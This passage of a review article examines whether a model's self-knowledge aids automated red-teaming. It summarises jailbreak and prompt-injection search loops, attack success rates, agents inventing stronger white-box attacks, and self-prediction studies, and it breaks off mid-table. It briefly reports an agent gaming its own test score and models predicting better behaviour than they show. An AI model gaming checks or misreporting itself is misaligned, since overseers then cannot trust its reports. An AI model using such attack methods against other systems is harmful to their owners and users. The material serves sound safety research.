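# Model self-knowledge and automated red-teaming: does a model that can predict its own failures make attacks easier to find?

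## What do self-knowledge and automated red-teaming mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue the text a user enters. Companies offer these models as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents that use tools and carry out tasks. A model's self-knowledge is what it can correctly report about its own behavior or internal states, for instance that it will get a certain long multiplication wrong or decline a certain request. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find failures before others do. In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, does the attacking.

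Most of the work in red-teaming is searching for the small fraction of inputs that make a well-trained model misbehave. A model that could predict its own failures might shorten that search for developers who want to repair it, and possibly for attackers too.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue almost anything, including a request for dangerous instructions, so developers train it further. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's traditional method as teaching a refusal boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on what the user seems to intend. They found this brittle because the model could answer one request and refuse another for exactly the same information if the second sounded more sinister.

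With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", a training method that scores the answer itself rather than only whether the model refused correctly. Each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* · *s*. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, but an answer that keeps to harmless generalities can still get a fair amount. This changes what a model must predict to anticipate its own failures. If a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, predicting whether it will refuse one is nearly the same as predicting whether it will fail. A model trained with safe-completions may answer a doubtful request safely, so a correct prediction that it will not refuse is little help in predicting whether it will do harm.

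A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training should prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct attacks, which come from the system's own user. In a related attack, indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads while working for someone else.

Developers defend against both with adversarial training, which means collecting attacks that work and training the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires specific examples of failure, so developers always need new ones. It mentions an initiative that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, but still describes modern systems as persistently vulnerable.

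### How an automated search works

An attack search is an automated process that looks for inputs that make a model fail. One model, the attacker, writes an input and sends it to the model under test, the target. A judge, which may be a third model or a simple check on what the target did, then decides whether the response counts as a failure. If it doesn't, the attacker uses the response and the verdict to write a revised input. Each input sent to the target is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make.

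OpenAI's GPT-Red is a large recent example. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model against a varied group of targets that were learning to resist it at the same time, and used the attacker to harden GPT-5.6. They also compared two ways of running one attacker model with the same number of queries. The attacker succeeded more often when it could read each result before trying again than when it made all its attempts independently, especially at larger query budgets. Feedback about failed attempts therefore helps the attacker, which is one reason to wonder whether feedback from the target about itself would help more.

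The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack produces the harmful outcome, as scored by a stated judge. Wallace and colleagues count a case as a success if at least one attempt works, so more attempts can raise the rate but never lower it. A success rate means little without the judge and the number of attempts allowed, and two rates are comparable only when both match.

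Defenders run the same loop, with an auditor in the attacker's role. In Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model converses with a target model, simulates the results of the target's tool calls, and rolls the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

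How an attacker can search depends on its access to the model. With white-box access, it has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would shift the output. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read outputs. Some kinds of access fall between the two. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker's access as black-box, but the attacker often sees the probabilities that the target model assigned to each piece of text. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights.

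### Four kinds of knowing

People use "self-knowledge" and "introspection" for several abilities that a security question has to keep apart.

Self-modeling is answering questions about one's own behavior correctly, whatever the source of the answer. For example, someone who correctly predicts on Monday that she will be late for dinner on Friday is self-modeling, whether she relied on her calendar, her habits, or the fact that traffic is bad on Fridays. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) use the term in this strictly behavioral sense in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They first measure what a model does, then ask it in a separate query what it would do, and score how well the two match.

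Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven of every ten days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. If it rains on 30 percent of days in her town, she can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30 percent chance every day, even though those forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

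An attack search cares about the umbrella. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. If it predicts a refusal every time it will be right 95 times, and it will be no help at all in finding the other five. Researchers therefore often measure sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory and captures how well a predictor separates two outcomes, independent of its bias toward either. If *H* is the share of real failures that the model flags in advance, and *F* the share of non-failures that it flags by mistake, then

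d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve. A model that flags failures and non-failures at the same rate has a d′ of zero. One that flags 84 percent of its failures and 16 percent of its non-failures has a d′ of about 2.

Introspection is narrower than self-modeling because it is self-knowledge that draws on the model's own internal states and not only on what an outsider could infer. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give an example of self-knowledge without introspection. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. The man can now correctly report that he has a fever, but only because he has read an instrument that anyone in the room could read. He would be introspecting if he noticed that he felt hot and shivery.

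The example is an objection to the looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which counts a model as introspecting if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process that connects the state to the description. The paper's test case was sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models and varied the kind of sentence. Whatever the true setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They were inferring the temperature from the text, and were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were.

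Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter conditions for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the description internally, not through text that the model has already written and can reread. If a model correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, the description is accurate but not grounded. Lindsey also requires the model to register the state internally before putting it into words, but concedes that the study's experiments do not show this directly.

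A model has privileged access when it can predict itself better than an equally capable outside predictor can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or your words. Introspection does not always bring this advantage. A husband who knows when his wife last ate may predict her hunger as well as she can report it, even though only she feels it.

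Definitions of privileged access differ in how hard they are to satisfy. Song and colleagues make it part of their definition of introspection, which must be more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. Aoki and colleagues call access strict when the model can recover a fact because its internal states encode it, but an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats privileged access and "second-order computation" as separate conditions of introspection. The second condition excludes a model that retrieves a stored fact about itself instead of monitoring the process behind its decision. Whether current models have any such access is disputed, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results mixed.

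A self-report is useful to a red-teamer searching for attacks if it is accurate, whether it comes from introspection or a retrieved fact. The common phrase "introspective accuracy" refers only to how closely a model's reports about itself match what it does, and doesn't imply privileged access. Privileged access bears on whether the red-teamer needed to ask the target at all or could have got an equally good prediction from another model.

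Some writers on attacks, including Wang, Hu and Wagner in *JULI*, use "introspection" to mean reading a model's output probabilities from outside. This is not self-knowledge, because the model produces no description of itself.

### Ranking, diagnosis and generation

An attack search could use a model's self-knowledge at three points. In a harmless example using arithmetic, a researcher could give the model ten multiplication problems and ask which it is likely to get wrong, show it a wrong answer it has just given and ask what went wrong, or ask it to write a new problem that it would get wrong.

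A model that can pick out its likely errors can rank inputs by how likely they are to make it fail. The inputs come from another source, and the model's self-report only determines which to test first. Sensitivity is the natural measure of this ability. Ranking helps only if asking the model about an input takes fewer resources than testing it, since each question is itself a query to the target. This condition is easier to meet when the test is a long agent task than when it is one short reply.

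Explaining an error means diagnosing why an input failed. This belongs to the revising step of the loop, where the attacker decides how to change an unsuccessful attempt. Here "failed" describes the attacker's attempt, which means the target succeeded, typically by refusing. The diagnosis needs to identify what actually caused the refusal, because a plausible but wrong explanation may misdirect the search.

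In generation, the model writes a new problem that it predicts it would fail. This is the most demanding task because the model has to search a huge space of inputs by itself, whereas in ranking it sorts a short list. Zeng and colleagues' benchmark includes some question types that involve generation and others that resemble ranking. A model that is good at one task may not be good at another. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, found that target models were better at diagnosing a failed attempt than at proposing the next one.

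### Who could use it

The same self-report is more useful to some people than to others. Uplift is the term for how much an ability adds to what an attacker could already do.

The developer has the model's weights, its training data and any unreleased versions. It can question the model as often as it likes, check the answers against what the model does, and train the model to report on itself more accurately. Most importantly, it can use what it learns to repair the model.

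A customer with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues write that the provider can monitor use of the model, filter inputs and outputs, and cut off malicious users, although some misuse is hard to detect. Someone who keeps asking a hosted model where its defenses are weak leaves a record. If the provider also finds the weakness, it can fix the model for everyone at once.

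None of this holds for someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. That person can run the model privately and retrain it, perhaps to be more forthcoming about itself, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. But Bengio and colleagues also note that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by further training, after which they no longer need a jailbreak for that model. They add that malicious actors may study an open model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

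Zeng and colleagues, who tested self-reports in a small red-teaming study, call self-modeling "potentially dual-use", meaning that it can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. A company's auditor can use a self-report to learn why a model refused a harmful request, but the same report, they write, "also helps an external attacker design a more targeted jailbreak". They also warn that self-reports are only advisory, even from a model trained to give them. Anyone who relies on one should first check it against the model's behavior, because an unreliable self-report can be worse than none.

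## How well do language models already find weaknesses in other models?

Attackers can find a target's weaknesses without asking the target about them. Automated searches already break most models some of the time, so a target's self-knowledge helps attackers only if it improves on those searches. How much it can improve on them depends largely on how capable the attacker is compared with the target and how thoroughly the developer has hardened the target.

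### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran four published jailbreak methods on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that none would refuse to attack. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Attackers had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and each pair's result is the success rate of its best method. The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law.

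Stronger models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost linearly with their exam scores. They were also harder to attack. Success fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

To turn this into a prediction, Panfilov and colleagues converted all scores and success rates with the function logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The capability gap δ is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For each target they fitted a straight line, which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. The median line across targets was

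logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

Suppose one model scores 73 percent on the exam and another scores 50 percent, a gap (δ) of about 1. The formula predicts that the stronger model will succeed in 72 percent of its attacks on the weaker one, and the weaker model in between 7 and 8 percent of its attacks on the stronger one. If their scores are equal, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31 percent.

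So a model attacking an equally capable one should succeed on nearly a third of harmful requests within 25 attempts, without any self-report from the target. This figure is rough and describes a typical target. Panfilov and colleagues left out several of Meta's early Llama models, which were far more robust than their exam scores would suggest. They attribute that robustness to unusually heavy safety training. On a second set of harmful requests, success rates were higher but the curves had the same shape.

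They also found that better judges inside the search loop did not lead the attacker to write better attempts, and success over 25 attempts barely changed. But better judges did raise the success rate when only their top-ranked attempt counted. Using self-knowledge to rank inputs would therefore help most when an attacker can make only a few attempts, provided the ranking is good.

Reasoning models can attack other models with very little setup. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four attacker models against nine target models on 70 harmful requests. For 97 percent of the requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm grade. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, gave such answers to only 3 percent of the requests.

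### Attacks on newer models

Every closed model in the capability-gap study outscored every attacker, so the study could not show how a frontier model does against its equals. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested this with indirect prompt injection. In each of 100 scenarios, a target agent worked on a user's task while the attacker controlled one piece of text the target would read. The attacker tried to make the target call an unrelated software tool. Most of these calls were harmless, so a target could not pass just by recognizing a dangerous action. The attacker was a group of agents that shared notes. A program checked whether the target made the call the attacker wanted.

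Gemini 3.6 Flash broke an average of 58 percent of scenarios within 150 queries across seven target models, and the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon broke 77 percent within the same limit. Argon succeeded at least 95 percent of the time against three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These three models do well on standard capability tests, so capability alone evidently does not make a model robust.

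Argon was a much harder target. Weaker Gemini attackers broke it in at most 1 percent of scenarios, while Argon broke itself in 13 percent, or 34 percent when allowed 320 queries. The tests ran without Google's external defenses, so the deployed product should be harder to attack than the model alone.

Kurakin and colleagues also let one attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the target's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The attacker's success rate rose from 0 to 8 percent against Argon and from 27 to 39 percent against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by only 2 points against two older Gemini models. A chain of thought gives the attacker information it would otherwise have to infer, but it is not quite a self-report, because the target writes it to do its task and not to describe itself.

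Letting Argon save successful strategies from earlier scenarios and reuse them in later ones made a bigger difference, raising its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 65 to 95 percent.

Training a model specifically to attack also makes it a better attacker, and a general exam score would not measure this improvement. OpenAI's GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues compared the two on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it could not query the target, and better when it could. GPT-Red beat both GPT-5.5 and the contestants by a wide margin. In the same setting, its average success rate was below 4 percent against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

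Attacks that do not adapt quickly become less effective as models improve, so an old success rate is a poor baseline for a new model. *SIR* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fixed, hand-written attack worked 16 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 4 percent on Opus 4.8 and never on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacker that learned from its own failures kept a substantial success rate on all three. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that all 40 attempts to reproduce well-known published attacks on frontier models failed.

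Adaptive attackers also have trouble when a target almost never fails. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra had no success with either one attempt or ten. Training first on the much weaker GPT-5-nano raised the success rate to only 0.9 percent with one attempt and 1.6 percent with ten. An attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Luna occasionally succeeded against Terra, so it had some successes to learn from. If every attempt fails, the attacker can't tell which came closest without some other signal. An accurate self-report from the target could provide that signal, so self-knowledge is most likely to matter for the most robust targets.

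### Refusing often is different from being robust

A target that refuses more often usually scores better in these tests, but a better score doesn't show that it is harder to break when it does answer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) separated how often a model refuses from how hard it is to break when it answers. The study covered three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests, and the attackers were open-weight models without safety training.

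Static attacks, which disguise a request in some fixed way, succeeded only 0.17 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Fable 5, over nearly 47,000 attempts on each. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises its input after seeing the target's response, did much better. The strongest was a tree search, which develops several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. More than half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step.

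Franco also tried a one-shot attack that rewrites the request to be more persuasive, without using feedback. Fable 5 looked the most robust of the three models against both attacks. But it often returned an empty response, which cannot count as harmful, so Franco recalculated the success rates using only the attempts that drew a reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
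| Tree search: success, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search: success, attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: success, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion: success, attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage disappears under tree search, and Franco concludes that this advantage came mainly from declining to engage. The differences between models remain under persuasion, so Fable 5 does seem more robust to that kind of attack.

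The recalculation is weakened because the three models replied to different sets of attempts. If Fable 5 stayed silent on the attempts most likely to break it, not replying helped protect it. The comparison between the two Fable models is also less clean than it appears in the table, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the difference between the two models defensible but its size uncertain.

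It can be unclear whether a model has refused or complied, which makes its predictions of its own refusals an even weaker guide to its failures. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's harmful answers to persuasion attacks and found that about a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language, then supplied what the attacker wanted. A model that predicted "I would refuse" in such a case would have anticipated how its answer opened but not the harmful content that followed.

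### How far to trust the success rates

Most of these success rates depend on another model's opinion of what is harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four automated judges against human labels on 596 responses. A judge's precision is the share of the responses it flags that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags. The two together determine how far a reported success rate is off:

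reported rate / true rate = recall / precision.

A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would overstate the success rate by about 17 percent. Three general chat models acting as judges had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 to 0.06, so the worst would detect less than a tenth of the true successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the opposite error, with automated judges considerably overestimating attack success on 6,442 responses with human-verified labels. In adversarial settings, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The direction of the error depends on the judge and the material, so no standard correction will fix published attack success rates.

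Repeated attempts can make a judge's false alarms much more of a problem. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attacker that never succeeds will still be credited with a success in about 40 percent of cases after 25 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40). Real errors are probably not independent, but false alarms could still inflate the 31 percent figure for evenly matched models, which counts the best of up to 25 attempts and relies on one fixed judge for all final scoring.

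Franco used a panel of five judges from different companies and required at least four to agree that an attack had succeeded. The strictest judge confirmed 20 percent of the apparent successes, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5 percent. Fable 5 ranked as the most robust model however many votes Franco required, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swapped places in the ranking when one or two votes were enough. The panel reviewed only responses that a first judge had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover successes that the first judge had missed. Kurakin and colleagues avoided relying on judges by choosing a goal that a program can check.

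### Agents that improve the attack methods

Language models can also research new attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents wrote and tested search algorithms for white-box attacks. An agent started with more than 30 published methods and their results, proposed a new method, ran it, and used the result to plan the next one.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the agent's best algorithm got past the screen 80 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for the best earlier method. A second independent run reached 75 percent. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best new algorithms succeeded against it every time, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier method after automated tuning. The agents had developed these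 algorithms on unrelated models, so the algorithms were not just exploiting a quirk of the target.

Most of the gains came from recombining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. Results were much worse when the agents started with only one earlier method, even though they could still search the internet. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game its own test score, which did not improve its results on unseen requests.

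*Claudini* argues that automated research of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defense, and that a defense that fails it cannot credibly be called robust. The attacks require the target's weights, so an ordinary customer of a hosted model cannot run them. A model's self-report would help someone who has the weights only if it added information that the gradients don't already provide.

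### Explanations inferred from outside

A successful attack does not come with an explanation of why it worked. Developers need one to make a repair that covers more than one input, and attackers could use one to adapt when the attack stops working. The target itself is one possible source, but in *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to get explanations without asking it.

Their researcher agent attacked two coding products, Claude Code and Codex, each running three different open-weight models. Before each attack, it had to write a hypothesis stating why the attack should work, what condition makes it possible, and what observation would prove the hypothesis wrong. After the attack, it compared the target's actions with the hypothesis. Only explanations that held up repeatedly went into the final collection of 117. One explanation was that the target accepted a claim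 of ownership instead of checking for authorization, which would have been refuted if the target had checked ownership.

Mao and colleagues then tested the explanations on new cases, with one attack per case and no feedback. Attacks built from the explanations succeeded 47.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 32.8 percent for the best of five earlier search methods. Finding the explanations also took fewer total queries than any of those methods used.

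Part of that lead came from a stronger attacker model. The researcher agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of the earlier methods generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues reran their own method with Qwen against one target model, it tied the best of four earlier methods on one benchmark, was barely ahead on another, and was clearly ahead only on the third. The earlier methods were also fairly weak baselines, since simply replaying the benchmarks' published attacks succeeded about 37 percent of the time.

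More convincingly, removing the requirement to say what would prove a hypothesis wrong lowered average success by 13.4 points, which erased nearly all of the method's lead over earlier methods. The benefit apparently came from explanations that had survived a test, so an untested self-report would not provide it.

The explanations also helped with repairs. Mao and colleagues wrote one patch for each family of weaknesses, aimed at the condition that made the attack possible, such as a missing authorization check before a privileged action. On AgentHazard, the benchmark where the attacks had worked best, the patches together cut the success rate by 41.11 points, 14.44 points more than the strongest general-purpose defense they tried. With the patches in place, 36.67 percent of the attacks still worked on Claude Code and 33.33 percent on Codex. The test replayed existing attacks, so it does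 not show how well the patches would work against an attacker that adapts to them.

An outside explanation may therefore replace a self-report for both attackers and defenders. The researcher agent inferred the targets' weaknesses from their behavior, without seeing their weights or private instructions. Much of what it learned also applied to other models. On AgentHazard, explanations found on one model and used against another were on average 88 percent as successful as explanations found on the target itself. Results varied widely between models, however. Explanations from MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded only 43 percent of the time on Kimi-K2.6, compared with 71 percent for explanations found on Kimi itself.

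The researcher agent ran between 28 and 100 attacks for each combination of product, model and benchmark to find its explanations. A target that could correctly diagnose its own failures might give the same explanation in a single reply.

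## How accurately can models predict their own behavior, including refusals?

A target model's diagnosis of its own failures would save work only if it were accurate. Models are good at predicting whether they will refuse a plainly worded request, but they are much worse at answering most other questions about themselves, including some that matter more when searching for attacks.

### Predicting refusals

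Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and hate speech, and used three wordings of each. The requests ranged from safe and educational to clearly harmful. Each of four models predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, without its prediction, and an automated classifier labeled the response as a refusal or an answer.

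Gondil measured sensitivity (d′) with a refusal, not a failure, as the event to detect. *H* is now the share of its refusals that a model predicted, and *F* is the share of the requests it answered for which it had wrongly predicted a refusal. A second quantity, the criterion *c*, measures bias:

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

A negative *c* means that the model leans toward predicting refusal, and a positive one means that it leans toward predicting an answer.

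Suppose two models each refuse 100 requests and answer another 100. The first predicts 84 of its refusals and raises 16 false alarms. Its d′ is about 2, its *c* is 0, and 84 percent of its predictions are right. The second predicts 98 of its refusals but raises 50 false alarms. Its d′ is also about 2, but its *c* is about −1 and only 74 percent of its predictions are right. The two models distinguish requests they refuse from requests they answer about equally well, but the second predicts refusal too often.

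| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.42 | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.86 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| Predictions made with top confidence | 65.2% | 85.4% | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy of those predictions | 96.4% | 98.3% | 89.8% | 76.3% |

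Llama resembles the second model in the example. It had higher sensitivity than GPT-5.2 but the lowest accuracy of the four models, because it predicted so many refusals that did not happen.

These d′ values are high partly because many of the distinctions were easy, such as predicting that a model will answer a chemistry homework question but refuse to help with a crime. Gondil therefore looked separately at requests near the refusal boundary, which a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. For these, d′ was between 0.5 and 2.1, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for requests that a model treated consistently. The overall values are higher than both because they also measure how well a model distinguishes obviously safe requests from obviously harmful ones.

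Near the boundary, only the two Claude models were clearly more accurate than a simple rule that always predicts the more common outcome for each request. With three wordings per request, a boundary request is generally one that the model refused once or twice out of three, so the rule would be right about 67 percent of the time. The Claude models were right between 75 and 79 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 66 percent of the time on requests it usually answered and 69 percent on those it usually refused. Llama's accuracies were 56 and 67 percent, respectively.

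Gondil also found that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent, and took this as a sign that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. The design can explain most of that gap, because three wordings can only give a refusal rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that did not happen and missed only 3 that did. Its error rate was highest, at 20.7 percent, on requests that Gondil had labeled "likely harmful". A red-teamer would want to find the requests of this kind that the model answered after predicting a refusal, but the predictions would have steered the red-teamer away from them.

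### Acting on confident predictions

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly calibrated, and Gondil proposes a system that would accept its confident predictions and send the others to a person. Sonnet 4.5 gave the top confidence rating to 85.4 percent of its predictions, and 98.3 percent of those were right. These figures imply that about 80 percent of its less confident predictions were right, so the predictions it rated lower were more likely to be wrong.

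Routing would fail with the other two companies' models. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2's less confident predictions were about 83 percent accurate, not far below the 89.8 percent for its confident ones, and 80 percent of its errors came with top confidence. Llama's less confident predictions were about 94 percent accurate, well above the 76.3 percent for its most confident ones, so a system that relied on the most confident predictions would have done worse than one that relied on the rest.

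*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports that models whose confidence in their answers was more informative gained more accuracy when they could skip the half of the questions they were least sure of. Their final accuracy still depended mainly on how good they were at answering the questions.

An attack search could use the same confidence ratings by starting with the requests the model is least sure it will refuse. That would work only with a well-calibrated model, and only for the kind of request Gondil tested.

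### Beyond plain requests

Gondil's requests were all plain, with no disguise, persuasive story or long conversation to get around the model's training. A jailbreak usually starts from a request that the target would refuse if asked plainly, and the attacker needs to know which change would make the target answer. A model could predict every plain refusal correctly without being able to identify that change. As Franco's results showed, how often a model refuses is also a poor guide to how hard it is to jailbreak.

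Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, gives some idea of what happens when the wording changes. Four models described their own rules for 45 categories of harm, such as whether they always refuse or make exceptions. Mittal then gave them 450 harmful requests, along with thousands of reworded versions. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to refuse without exception in 36 of the 45 categories, but its behavior fit those rules only 21 percent of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini kept to its stated rules 80 percent of the time, though it gave no clear rule for 13 categories. Rewording made every model refuse less:

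| | Refused, original requests | Refused, reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% |

The exact figures are uncertain. A first-pass check counted any substantial reply as compliance unless it contained one of 48 refusal phrases, so it could have missed refusals phrased differently. Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1, which judged the harder cases, as independent of the four models tested, but it was one of them. Even so, the drop is so large that a model's general account of its rules probably predicts little about how it responds to reworded requests.

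The ranking of models in Gondil's results depends on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and the main analysis counted these partial refusals as refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, but by only 0.3 points for Llama, which tends to answer or refuse outright. GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8 percent, well below Llama's 79.7 percent. The definition is likely to matter more as developers train models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing.

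The classifier is also a source of some doubt. Gondil checked 100 of its labels and reports full agreement on clearly safe requests, but did no formal human check of the boundary cases, where labels are hardest to assign. The paper also reports 3,754 data points, although three wordings of 300 requests for four models would give 3,600. These problems leave the boundary figures rough, but they don't undermine the finding that models can predict their refusals in clear cases.

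Refusal may also be unusually easy to predict, since developers train it deliberately and harmful requests usually look harmful. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested other behaviors, including giving in to a user's pushback, misusing tools and lying under pressure. They compared predicted and measured rates for 12 models on nine evaluations, counting three frontier models twice because they ran them with and without reasoning. When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions were almost unrelated to its behavior (average correlation +0.04). Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, less than a third of the maximum that measurement noise would have allowed.

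The errors also tended to make the model look better than it was. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user objected, whatever the subject. On a benchmark of misuse under pressure, predicted rates were on average 42 points too low. An auditor who took such predictions at face value would conclude that there was nothing to look for.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models whether they would succeed at a task before they tried it. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. That is unfortunate, because ranking tests by the model's predicted chance of failure would save the most testing on long agent tasks.

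### Nine questions about one's own behavior

The self-modeling benchmark by Zeng and colleagues covers a wider range of questions. They took examples from four datasets: grade-school math problems, programming exercises, questions that test for social bias, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. For most tasks they recorded how a model responded to a prompt, often with and without a small change such as an added hint, and then asked the model about its own responses.

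Raw scores can mislead here just as they do when a model always predicts a refusal. If small changes to a prompt alter a model's answer in only 5 percent of cases, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple predictor:

skill = model's score − simple predictor's score.

The simple predictor always makes the same prediction, either the model's most common outcome or its average. In the 5 percent example, it also scores 0.95, so the model's skill is 0. Skill can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the model predicted its own behavior less accurately than the simple predictor did.

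The table shows the average skill of three small open-weight models on each of the nine tasks, before and after Zeng and colleagues trained the models on self-modeling questions.

| Question to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change to the prompt alter your answer? | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| How likely is this change to alter your answer? | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Which of three changes is most likely to alter your answer? | +0.02 | +0.10 |
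| Which part of the prompt most affects your answer? | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| How confident were you when you answered? | −0.19 | −0.06 |
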